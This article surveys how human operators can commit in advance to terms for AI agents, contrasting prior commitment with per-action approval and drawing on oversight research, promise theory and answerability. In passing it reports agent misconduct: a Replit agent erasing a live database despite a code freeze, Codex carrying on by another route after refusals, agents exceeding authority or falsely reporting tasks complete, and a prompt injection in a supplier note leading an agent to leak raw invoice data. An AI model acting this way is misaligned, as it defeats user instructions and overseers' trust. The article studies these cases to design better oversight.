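# Binding human operators to commitments before an AI agent acts

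## What it means for an operator to commit before an AI agent acts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages, booking travel and paying bills. It can work for hours with nobody watching. One view is that the person who starts it owes it to others to say beforehand what the agent is for, what it may do, when it must stop and what they themselves will do if the work goes wrong, and that others should be able to hold them to it. Such a statement is a prior commitment. The main alternatives are approval, where a human says yes or no to each proposed action, and after-the-fact review, where someone examines the work once it is done.

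### Agent, run and operator

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and conventional programs. An agent interacts directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking site, whereas a chatbot interacts only with its user. An agent can also work from incomplete instructions instead of following a fixed procedure as a conventional program does. Its actions therefore reach third parties, and nobody has listed those actions in advance. A run is one period of this work, from when someone starts the agent to when it stops.

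The operator is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and is responsible for it. Philosophers and economists call the operator the "principal", and the term in EU law is "deployer". Inside a company, the operator can be hard to identify. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, put the human user and the operator on separate layers. The user makes the request, while the operator picks the model and tools, sets the policies, supplies the credentials and takes operational responsibility. The two can conflict, as when an employee asks for something that company policy forbids, so a commitment has to name the person or body that makes it.

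A finance manager might leave an agent to pay 400 invoices overnight. The agent may pay at most 5,000 euros on any one invoice and 60,000 euros in total. It may not add new payees, and it must stop after finding three invoices that don't match the company's purchase records. The manager also commits to reporting any breach of these terms within 24 hours. The total limit restricts combinations of payments that the per-invoice limit would allow. It averages 150 euros per invoice, and twelve payments of 5,000 euros would use up the whole night's budget.

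### Instruction, permission, approval and commitment

An instruction such as "Pay the invoices that fall due this week" gives the agent a goal but leaves most of the means open. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and does not specify whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket.

Even with plainer requests, readers disagree about what the words allow. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models and three human annotators matched pairs of short scenarios. In one pair, the agent proposes the same calendar edit in both scenarios, but the user asked for that edit in one and only for a review of the next day's conflicts in the other. When the user had not asked for the action, every model's willingness to go ahead fell by at least 78 percentage points, while the humans' share of votes for acting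 fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. The annotators were just three computer-science students, but their disagreement suggests that an operator can hardly count on outsiders to infer the intended limits of a short request.

A permission determines what the agent may do, whether or not anyone has asked the agent to do it. Permission is also separate from technical access. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent can hold a valid access token and still lack the authority for a particular request. The invoice agent may well be able to send 9,000 euros from the company's account even though the manager has withheld permission.

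Approval is narrower because it is a human's yes or no to one proposed action or plan. If the agent asks to pay a 5,400-euro invoice and the manager says yes, the manager has approved only that payment.

An operator gives instructions, permissions and approvals to the agent, but makes a commitment to other people, such as the company's finance director, auditors or suppliers, about what the operator will do. The same words can serve both purposes, which is probably why people confuse the two. For example, "no payment above 5,000 euros" restricts a permission when it is entered in the agent's settings, but becomes a commitment when the manager emails it to the finance director, who can later quote it back to the manager.

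Computer scientists have a compact notation for this. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, draw on earlier work about software agents and write a commitment as six items:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

A debtor x owes a creditor y some action α once a condition φ comes true. x then has a time window δ to perform α, and ρ stands for whatever would release x. In the manager's last undertaking, x is the manager, φ is a breach of the terms, α is a report and δ is 24 hours. y and ρ are missing, since nobody has said who should receive the report or who could excuse the manager from sending it. It is also unclear whether the 24 hours run from the breach or from the manager's discovery of it, and for an overnight run the difference could be ten hours. A commitment record, the document or data file that holds the commitment, should settle such points before the agent starts.

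### What a commitment can contain

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe what the operator specifies in advance as a "normative agenda" covering the purposes of the work, the boundaries of what the agent may do, broader considerations for cases that the rules leave open, and triggers for handing control back to a human. If the operator is to be held to the agenda afterwards, it should also include a test of success and a statement of what the operator will do if a given condition is met.

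| Part | In the invoice run |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay the supplier invoices that are due |
| Permitted actions | Pay existing payees; add no new ones |
| Limits | 5,000 euros per invoice, 60,000 euros in total |
| Escalation conditions | Stop after three mismatches and hand over to the manager |
| Test of success | Missing. It could be that by morning the agent has either paid each invoice exactly once or listed it with a reason |
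| The operator's own conduct | Report any breach within 24 hours |

The money limits are constraints that software can check before a payment goes through. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists other terms that a machine could enforce, including named resources, time limits and dual control, which requires a second person to agree.

Priorities are harder to write down. If the 400 invoices add up to more than 60,000 euros, the agent has to leave some out, and the manager has not specified which. Perhaps small suppliers who need the cash should come first. Baum and colleagues describe a similar gap with an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good local reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, a pattern the research leader would disown. They propose asking the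 operator to spell out such priorities as far as possible, without expecting a complete list, and to revise them after seeing what the agent did.

### Why operators can promise only their own conduct

Most rows of the table describe what the agent will or will not do, which, strictly speaking, the manager cannot promise. This limit comes from promise theory, a framework for describing cooperation between independent actors that began as a way to model a software agent called CFEngine. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, explains the theory's basic rule that an agent, whether a person or software, can make promises only about its own conduct. Burgess means this as a point about control. One party can command another, which he calls an imposition, but the other may be unable or unwilling to comply, so the command does not determine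 what happens.

In promise theory, a promise is weaker than the commitment an outsider would want from an operator. *Program Promises* (2008) defines a promise as a statement about behaviour that is still unverified, and *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) describes it as "neither a guarantee, nor an obligation". A supplier whose money has gone missing wants an obligation. Promise theory shows whose conduct a promise can cover, but the obligation has to come from an employer, a contract or the law.

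An AI agent is a tool, and people can make promises about a tool if it is predictable enough, as when a baker promises that the oven will be hot by six. Burgess treats things that make no decisions of their own as fully determined by their users, and a payment filter that rejects every transfer above 5,000 euros comes close to this. A language-model agent is less predictable. Pochampally cites AuthorizationBench, an earlier set of 286 tasks, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. The tasks came from real cases of overreach, so the rate on routine work may be lower, but it would have to be very much lower before a manager could safely promise that the agent will stay within its limits.

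The manager can turn each line into a promise about their own actions. They can promise to remove the agent's access to the payee list, to run it only through an account that rejects transfers above 5,000 euros, and to test that setting before going home. They can also promise that after three mismatches they will keep the agent switched off until they have looked at the invoices. If no setting guarantees the result, they can promise a remedy, such as compensating a supplier for a loss. These promises don't reduce the operator's responsibility. Burgess assigns ultimate responsibility for an agent to its owner, and he does not limit it to outcomes the owner could have promised.

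Operators also have to be able to do what they promise. Tang and colleagues use "empty commitment" for a promise that nothing in the speaker's situation can carry out, such as a chatbot's offer to send a reminder tomorrow when it has no scheduler. Their subject is software, but a manager who goes to bed after promising to answer every query from the agent within five minutes has done much the same. An agent's own assurances cannot replace the operator's. When given no tools and no information about their set-up, four small open-weight models promised what they could not do, or claimed to have done it already, in 45.9% of replies to requests for later action. A frontier model did so in 4.4%.

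### Precommitment in Schelling and Elster

The idea that people can gain by giving up options is much older than AI. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and still get home. The philosopher Jon Elster called this precommitment, or self-binding, which in Verbeek's account means acting now to leave fewer alternatives open later. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, focused on how commitments affect other people. In his example, a buyer willing to pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house bets a third party 5,000 dollars that he will pay no more than 16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over 21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who sees the bet has to settle for 16,000. By the mid-1970s, as Fontaine (2024) recounts in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, Schelling had turned from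 controlling others to self-control, such as the smoker who wants to put tomorrow's cigarette out of reach. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, observed that private vows lack the enforcement that contracts have. An investor will chase a borrower who does not repay, but nobody has a reason to check on a man who vows to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. A finance manager who locks the payment limit before leaving binds their future self, who might want to raise it at midnight. If the manager also tells the finance director about the limit, the director can hold them to it, and outsiders mostly need this second kind of commitment from an operator. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, cautioned that he had come to think people in politics mostly try to bind others, as Ulysses also did when he put wax in the rowers' ears. A company whose "commitment" consists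 only of rules for its agents and junior staff has likewise bound others but not itself.

### Record, software and consequences

A commitment can bind because it is on record, because software enforces it, or because the operator loses something by breaking it. It may bind in one of these ways but not the others.

An operator who puts the terms on record, where someone else can read them, stakes their reputation on them. Schelling noted that this requires the audience to know both what the person said and how things turned out. An operator who keeps the terms in a private file could rewrite them later. One way to prevent this is to publish a cryptographic commitment in advance, which is a short code that fixes a hidden text. The terms also have to refer to something people can observe. When a government agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", nobody can measure whether it has complied,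 so Schelling expected the parties to settle on some visible marker, even an arbitrary one. A promise to "report within 24 hours" includes a marker of this kind, which a promise to "supervise the agent responsibly" lacks.

Software can enforce a limit when nobody is awake. The payment system rejects an invoice for 5,001 euros at any hour, and mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay, apply the same idea to shopping. But software can act only on facts that reach it in digital form. Chan and colleagues raise this problem with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that transfer money when a condition holds. They note that a smart contract about the state of a building needs a reliable data feed from the building. In the invoice run, a program can easily compare an amount with a ceiling, but checking whether the goods arrived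 is much harder. The limit's effect also depends on who can switch it off. If only the manager holds the administrator password, the limit restrains the agent but hardly restrains the manager. It would restrain the manager too if a colleague held the password for the night instead.

The consequences of breaking a commitment can be legal, financial or professional. Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because without it they would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts. Escrow, where a third party holds the money until the conditions are met, works without a lawsuit. For the manager, the consequence might be a disciplinary hearing, but only if someone notices the breach and acts on it. The promise to report is therefore the most likely to go unenforced. Software can enforce the payment caps, but it cannot make a manager write an honest account of a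 failure. If the finance director never asks for one, the manager faces no consequence for staying silent.

### Before, during and after the run

Baum and colleagues divide an agent's work into phases of specification, action and inspection. The operator makes prior commitments during specification, gives approval during action and reviews the work during inspection. In the invoice example, the manager finishes the commitment record at six in the evening, sends it to the finance director, sets the account limits and starts the agent. After that, a human could change the run only by intervening, and the manager is asleep. Suppose the agent finds the third mismatch at 1.40 a.m., after 230 payments, and stops. In the morning the manager examines the three invoices, decides whether to approve a restart, and later reviews the log. If the log shows a payment to a new payee, the duty to report it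 applies even after the run has ended.

Commitments made before a run also shape approval during it and review afterwards. An escalation condition sets in advance when the agent must seek approval, and the commitment record can give a reviewer a standard for judging the log. Baum and colleagues treat advance specification and later intervention as complements for this reason, and they expect each inspection to change the terms of the next run. Changes during a run need more care. If the manager raises the limit on total payments to 80,000 euros at seven in the morning because suppliers are waiting, that is an approval, and the record should show it as a departure from the original terms. If the manager overwrites the old figure, a reviewer will judge the night's payments by a limit that did not exist when the agent made them.

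## The case for committing before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues make the most developed argument for prior commitment. They begin with the difficulty of supervising an agent only by reacting to it. Their main example is the research leader's secretary agent, which sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If the agent handles forty items an hour and she takes a minute to approve each one, she spends forty minutes of every hour on work she meant to delegate. If she instead lets the agent run and checks the overall pattern occasionally, she sees a harmful pattern only after it has formed.

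This argument builds on older work about supervising machines and people. The engineer Thomas Sheridan split a supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring suffers most as automation grows, because attention drifts and odd events start to look normal. The supervisor's useful work therefore moves to the stages before and after the run. Managers already delegate this way when they set goals and limits, leave the subordinate alone and judge the result. But a human subordinate picks up a great deal that nobody writes down, and a manager can always ask whether the subordinate understands why something matters. Neither is reliable with an AI agent, so the operator has to put those unspoken expectations into words.

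Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, had already distinguished this kind of oversight from live monitoring and periodic review. A self-driving car makes an emergency stop faster than any human could step in, but a human can set the braking system's sensitivity beforehand. They count this as oversight rather than just product design because it concerns a particular deployment and the human can revise the settings after seeing the results.

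The argument is stronger against approval than against periodic review. A research leader who checked the refusals every evening could catch a bad pattern within a day, but she would still need some reason to sort the refusals by type of sender. Baum and colleagues have a better point here, that she can't work out from the agent's actions alone what requirements they were supposed to meet as a whole, however often she reviews them.

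### The normative agenda

Philosophers who write about control over machines distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on the next action (brake now, send this draft), from distal reasons, which are the plans, values and duties behind that action. A self-driving car can handle every junction well and still fail to follow its passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A system "tracks" a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The research leader could test for this by removing "supervision comes before press enquiries" from her instructions. If the agent still declined exactly the same meetings, it had not been tracking that priority.

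An operator writes down the distal reasons in the normative agenda. Under purposes, the research leader would say which purpose takes priority when two conflict. Under authorisation boundaries, she might let the agent draft routine replies but forbid it to send unpublished manuscripts outside the group. Her considerations would include mentoring, confidentiality and the group's reputation. Besides the obvious escalation conditions, such as high stakes or an unfamiliar situation, Baum and colleagues want some that detect drift across many actions. A third refusal to the same student in one week might be one such condition.

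She doesn't have to invent all of this, because much of it comes with her roles as a supervisor, a member of an institution with confidentiality rules and a party to a contract with a funder. These roles can conflict, for instance when a student urgently needs an hour of her time on the day the funder expects a report. Most entries also have exceptions. She may normally decline unsolicited press requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator.

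Baum and colleagues therefore reject a closed list of rules and ask for reasons that other reasons can override. As a result, no simple filter can check such an agenda the way it can check a payment against a spending cap. They instead combine training that makes the model responsive to the agenda with limits built into the agent and limits placed around it, such as restricted network access. They concede that if no available mechanism can make the agent respond to the agenda, the operator has only stated an intention.

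The agenda also binds the research leader, since it is "not just set, it holds". She measures the agent's record against it, and other people may hold her to it. The record must therefore be readable by anyone with standing to object, such as a neglected student or a collaborator whose confidential draft reached the wrong people.

### A week with the secretary agent

The agent declines a meeting because the slot is taken, the sender is unfamiliar or the topic is marginal. Students tend to ask at short notice, when time is already committed to journalists and collaborators, so most of the refusals go to students. Similarly, each time the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript, the recipient has asked for it and is, at least in principle, a peer. After half a dozen such messages, the confidential paper is circulating more widely than the research leader would have allowed, even though she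 might have approved any one of them.

She finds both problems when she inspects the week's record, and rewrites the agenda for the next round. According to Baum and colleagues, inspection reveals commitments that operators held but had not written down, and cases where the agent had to choose between considerations that nobody had ranked. It also gives the people affected an occasion to object. They call the process a spiral because each round should improve the agenda. Rounds can range from a query in the middle of a run to a complete rethink when the operator changes jobs.

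The example gives only limited support for prior commitment. The agenda did not help the students who asked in the first week, because nobody had written that supervision came first, and a review found the problem. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out a draft agenda on simulated cases, which might have caught it earlier. Without such a trial, the benefit starts in the second round, when the research leader can test the agent against an explicit priority and the students can quote it.

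Revision is also awkward when an agent works continuously, as the secretary agent does, because every edit the research leader makes could overwrite the old terms. She stays bound only if she keeps dated versions of the terms.

### From duty to answerability

Baum and colleagues go on to argue that setting the agenda discharges a moral duty, and that this determines how others should judge the operator later. They have in mind a worry known as the responsibility gap. If people are responsible only for what they could control and foresee, and nobody controlled or foresaw what the agent did, then nobody is responsible for the harm. Their argument has three premises:

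1. Roles carry duties to guard against particular harms. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against injuring the patient.
2. The agenda sets out what the operator's role requires of them, so it rests on duties of the same kind.
3. When the activity is running an agent, guarding against harm consists in specifying, monitoring and refining the terms on which the agent acts. The operator has nothing further to do in that role.

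They conclude that an operator fulfils the duty by setting and maintaining the agenda. They add the legal philosopher Antony Duff's principle that what people must answer for after an event depends on what they had to guard against beforehand. Suppose the agent sends a manuscript to the wrong person. The research leader's responsibility then depends on whether her agenda protected confidentiality as well as her position required, and whether she inspected the agent's work often enough for the risks involved, rather than on whether she foresaw that particular message.

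The third premise is the most doubtful, because an operator might instead have to leave the agent switched off. Baum and colleagues respond by widening what "setting the agenda" means. Going through the motions doesn't count, and if nobody can properly oversee a system, the duty is to hold off using it. These additions make the premise hard to deny but less informative, because "setting the agenda" now covers nearly everything a careful operator would do. In practice, anyone judging the operator's conduct still has to ask both whether the agent's record fits the agenda and whether the agenda was good enough, so an operator can't escape blame by writing a lax agenda and sticking to it.

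The operator owes an answer, which is different from deserving blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, calls this strict moral answerability. Under it, people must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. His example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Because the driver had a duty to guard against hitting people, the family may demand an account and he has to give one. He can simply say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Strict liability in law is harsher because a person who shows that they took care is still liable, whereas the driver who shows this escapes blame.

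The research leader can answer the student in several ways. She can justify the refusals if other commitments had to come first that week, or offer an excuse if the agenda had a gap she could not reasonably have noticed. She can also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these applies, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed the request.

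Strict answerability is not in itself a reason to commit beforehand, because an operator who wrote nothing down also contributed to the harm, had the same duty and so owes an answer. But the agenda helps the research leader give hers. She can produce the terms she set, the log of what the agent did and her notes from each inspection, while an operator without these records has to rely on memory.

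### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the faultless driver has anything to answer for. On his account, people answer for what reflects their judgement, as shown by their still endorsing their reasons afterwards or by its making sense for them to change how they decide. The lorry driver has no cause to change anything. Neither does a research leader with a sound agenda and proper checks if a confidential draft leaks through an exchange that no earlier record had revealed. Shoemaker adds that people need an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they are doing, which they lack when the harm is unforeseeable.

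Baum and colleagues adopt a reply Kiener made elsewhere. He grants that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to reasons, but says this opportunity can come earlier. A driver who checks the brakes before setting out is already responding to the reasons against running people over, even if he can do nothing at the moment of the accident. The research leader has such an opportunity each time she writes or revises the agenda.

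This answers the point about opportunity but does less to answer the point about judgement, because a person who took every precaution used the opportunity well, and Shoemaker can still ask what remains to explain. Kiener therefore offers a second argument, drawing on the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who misses today's trip to the beach, for example, owes the children one tomorrow. The driver cannot undo the accident, so the next best thing includes answering to the family, and shrugging it off as bad luck would disrespect them. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive. His later book on the case (Kiener 2025) treats it as a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true.

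Operators have little at stake in who is right, because the disputed duty is to give an account, which takes fairly little effort for anyone who has kept a record. Even on Shoemaker's view, somebody has to examine that record to find out whether the operator was at fault.

### Who answers for which failure

Baum and colleagues sort failures into four kinds by the stage at which they occur. Two are mainly the responsibility of the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market.

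| Failure | What goes wrong | With the secretary agent | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuited to the job | She never wrote that supervision takes priority | Operator |
| Translation | The system fails to put the agenda into a form the agent can take up | It reduces "students first, except before a funder's deadline" to a keyword filter | Provider |
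| Compliance | The agent does not act within the agenda | It forwards the manuscript although the boundaries forbid it | Provider |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the record against the agenda | She skips the review, or the log is too long for any human to read | Operator if she skipped it, provider if the log is unreadable |

The compliance row suits someone who bought a finished product and used it carefully. It suits the finance manager less well if the manager could have run the agent through an account that rejects large transfers but didn't. Compliance failures can also be hard to see. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed that they were not. An operator who inspects only the agent's reports would miss these failures.

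A provider's failure does not excuse the operator. If both contributed to a harm that each had a duty to guard against, each is answerable for all of it. Kiener rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, do cut the pie. They define a party's causal contribution as the difference it made to the probability of the harm:

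κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had that party's decisions been neutralised)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not. The shares add up to 1, together with a remainder for institutions that could have closed the gap but didn't. Suppose a leak had a probability of 0.9, and that neutralising the operator's decisions would have cut this to 0.6, and neutralising the provider's to 0.3. Then κ is 0.3 for the operator and 0.6 for the provider. If both could have foreseen the leak and there is no remainder, the operator bears a third of the responsibility and the provider two thirds. If only the provider could have foreseen it, the operator's share is zero, whereas Kiener would still expect the operator to answer for the leak. The two schemes may suit different purposes, because compensation can be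 divided among parties but a partial explanation is of little use.

Kiener admits that his own view can make too many people answerable for a complicated system, including its engineers, testers, designers, regulators and users. A victim cannot pursue them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone can ease this problem by openly taking responsibility, which permits others to turn to that person without injustice. An operator who signs a commitment record takes that responsibility before the run. A supplier with a missing payment may care more about having a name to start with than about the theory of duties behind it.

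### A standard fixed beforehand

A prior commitment also fixes the standard before anyone knows the result. Hu and colleagues argue that, without agreed requirements, "every party defines responsible deployment on its own terms" and no objective criterion can settle whether anyone has breached an obligation. They describe an agent that combines several add-on skills, each of which passed its own safety review, but which together break regulations. Every supplier can point to a passed review, and nobody had set out beforehand what each party was bound to do. Their main proposed remedy is a running record of who contributed what, but judging that record still requires a standard.

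Suppose the invoice agent pays 391 of the 400 invoices and leaves out nine without giving a reason. If the manager never wrote down a test of success, they can call it a good night because almost 98% were paid. If the commitment record had required the agent to pay each invoice or list it with a reason, the manager would have to count nine failures. Even an honest manager might prefer the first description. Psychologists have tested how far people shift their criteria once they know an outcome.

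Standards set early can still be bad. An operator who expects scrutiny has a motive to promise little, or to promise vaguely. Baum and colleagues partly address this by measuring the agenda against what the operator's role requires, which the operator does not choose. That should work reasonably well for doctors, accountants or research supervisors, whose duties other people know. It gives much less guidance about a private person whose agent books holidays.

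### Blocking the agent until someone has judged

Other writers would stop the agent from acting until a human has committed to something. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* proposes software that allows an action only under an Intent, an authorisation written beforehand by an accountable human or institution. An Intent states the goal in plain language, sets limits that a program can test and gives guidance for borderline cases. It also has an expiry date and names the person who takes over when a request falls outside it. For example, an Intent might let a finance agent recommend spending while the company has at least six months' cash left, and otherwise require it to refer the matter to the chief financial officer. The agent cannot write or change an Intent. A second language model checks for proposals that meet the limits but defeat their purpose, and it can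 make the program's verdict stricter but not more lenient.

In *LERA*, Liu (2026) proposes a system architecture with a more general block. Liu argues that most automated systems execute by default unless somebody interrupts them, and that even approval procedures can be bypassed. LERA reverses the default. One layer judges whether execution should happen at all, and a separate gate blocks every route to action until it receives that judgement. Liu compares this to a circuit breaker, which must be closed before current can flow. The arrangement causes delay, which Liu accepts in order to keep humans in charge of irreversible actions.

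Baum and Laux distinguish a human at a "gate", who must contribute before a process can produce anything, from a human at a "switch", who can change the outcome of a process that otherwise runs without them. LERA puts a gate in front of execution. Once her agenda is in force, the research leader has a switch, because the agent keeps answering messages whether or not she is at her desk. The proposals also differ in content. An agenda sets out what the agent is for and what it must respect. Liu deliberately leaves open what the judgement contains and who or what forms it, but insists that responsibility for irreversible actions stays with humans or institutions they govern. Liu is concerned with whether the judgement has force and leaves its quality to others, so a manager who pressed "yes" without reading anything would satisfy the gate.

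Liu does not specify how much one judgement can cover. If every payment needs its own judgement, LERA amounts to approving each action, with stricter enforcement, and 400 requests in a night would wear anyone down. The more useful reading seems to be that one judgement can open the gate for a whole run. LERA and the agenda would then work well together, because the payment account would stay locked until the manager had filed a commitment record, and no operator could skip that step in a hurry. Neither Haryanto nor Liu reports a working system, so "non-bypassable" is so far a requirement that someone would have to meet.

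Baum and colleagues say that operators need systems that let them express reasons with exceptions, check the agent's record against those reasons and make revisions that take effect promptly. They doubt that current systems meet these conditions in any demanding sense, and conclude that operators should defer high-risk uses until systems do. Anyone who accepts their whole argument would therefore leave some agents switched off, even if the agenda were good.

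### Illusory control, moral luck and the single operator

An agenda, a log and a calendar of reviews look like control even if nobody reads them. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call it "oversight theatre". They reply that a genuine agenda, unlike a checklist, contains reasons and exceptions, that genuine inspection follows the agent's work as a whole, and that the operator remains answerable whatever the paperwork looks like. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion, but say it makes the illusion easier to identify. The first two signs help only someone who looks closely, and a company could have a language model write an agenda full of plausible reasons in a minute. The third reply is better because operators gain much less from theatre if they must answer regardless of their paperwork, though somebody still has to demand the answers.

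The objection from moral luck is that people's standing can depend on things beyond their control. Two research leaders might write the same agenda with the same care. One leader's students book weeks ahead and nothing goes wrong, while the other's ask at the last minute and lose their supervision. Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda only moves the luck to whether its text happens to cover the cases that come up. Others may then treat bad luck as bad drafting. Baum and colleagues reply that both leaders are answerable either way, and that anyone who could not reasonably have seen the gap has an excuse. This protects the unlucky leader in principle, but in practice nobody will ask the lucky one to explain herself, and a committee that already knows about the harm will have to decide whether the unlucky one should have foreseen it.

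Baum and colleagues also ask a lot of the people involved. The operator needs time to read records and revise the agenda, and the people affected need recognised standing and the means to object. A doctoral student may hesitate to demand an account from the person who will examine their thesis or write their reference.

The paper's largest restriction is that it covers only a single human operator in an identifiable role. It leaves out oversight shared by several people, agents that negotiate with one another, and operators that are institutions, because responsibility in those cases needs separate work. This excludes much commercial use. In the invoice run, for example, the manager sets the limits, the company owns the account and the finance director receives the promise. The paper argues that setting an agenda could count towards the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires,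 but many operators under that law will be organisations. It also notes that an employer's policy may dictate parts of an agenda, but does not settle whether the employee or the employer must answer for them.

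## The case for approving each action as it comes

The research leader did not write down that supervision comes first until her agent had turned students away. If the agent had asked her before each refusal, she would have seen a student's name and could probably have judged that case without any written priorities. People who favour approval think that humans generally judge best when they can see the exact action, its target and its consequences, so the decision should wait until those exist. At six in the evening the finance manager can only think about payments in general, but by 2 a.m. there is a specific payment to judge, with a supplier, an amount and a bank account number that changed last Tuesday.

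*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and argues that the right permission depends on the user and the context. A rule that only recognised airlines may receive passport details would obstruct someone who books through a specialist travel service, and would be too lax for someone who never wants to share them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Respondents judged requests by scope, risk, reversibility and fit with the task, and 63.6% looked more closely at unexpected requests, which nobody can list beforehand.

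UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, describes a case from July 2025 that approval might have prevented. Nine days into a project on Replit, a platform for building software, an agent changed the live database despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. It erased records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies, though the user later restored them. The user had set a limit in advance, but only in words, and no human saw the exact change before it ran. A software block would have worked too, and the slides recommend both blocks and approval.

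### What a good approval contains

In the slides' scheme, an approval covers one exact effect on one exact state of affairs, never a goal. The agent prepares the action without carrying it out, and the human approves a record of its targets, values, timing and preconditions. Software ties the approval to a code computed from that record, so any later edit to the record cancels the approval. The approval also names the approver, works only once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before the action runs, the software checks the preconditions again, and afterwards it stores a receipt of what happened.

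For the 5,400-euro invoice, the manager would approve paying that amount into a specific account, provided nobody has already paid the invoice and the account number hasn't changed. If someone edits the account number four minutes later, the approval lapses and the agent has to prepare a new request. If the manager is asleep, the payment doesn't go out.

Prompts in coding agents often fall short of this because they show a command but not its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command for cleaning up and rebuilding a project, which deletes only regenerable files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container, has a language model judge the observed changes, and then keeps or undoes them. On 102 tasks where an innocent-looking tool destroyed a protected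 file, harm got through in 7.8% of cases, compared with at least 35.3% for the existing systems tested. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless counterparts. A human approver could use the same kind of report, although restoring a container cannot undo effects outside it, such as a bank transfer.

Even an exact description of an action's effect can mislead a reviewer who sees nothing else. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. In an experiment where 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, reviewers with a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Those who also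 saw the exact details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Those whose screen spelled out the combined consequence approved 24.2%, though this last improvement could be chance. The experiment didn't test the restriction and the log separately, but a reviewer could hardly spot this breach without knowing what the user had ruled out. Approval therefore seems to work better when reviewers can compare the action with a prior statement.

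A refusal also needs a defined scope. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish "not this action" from "not by any means".

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

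These designs all assume that the human reads the request. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, another coding agent, tested that assumption directly and reported the test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

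The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their decisions to the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

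Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed level. This pattern is called approval fatigue, where reviewers who face many requests stop reading them. Some of the drop may have another cause, since people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue also can't explain why fairly fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

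The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing there could be harmed. A developer connected to a live customer database might well check more carefully, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often people catch danger in their own work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it had a product change to justify.

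Anthropic's evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed to the 11% that auto mode let through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

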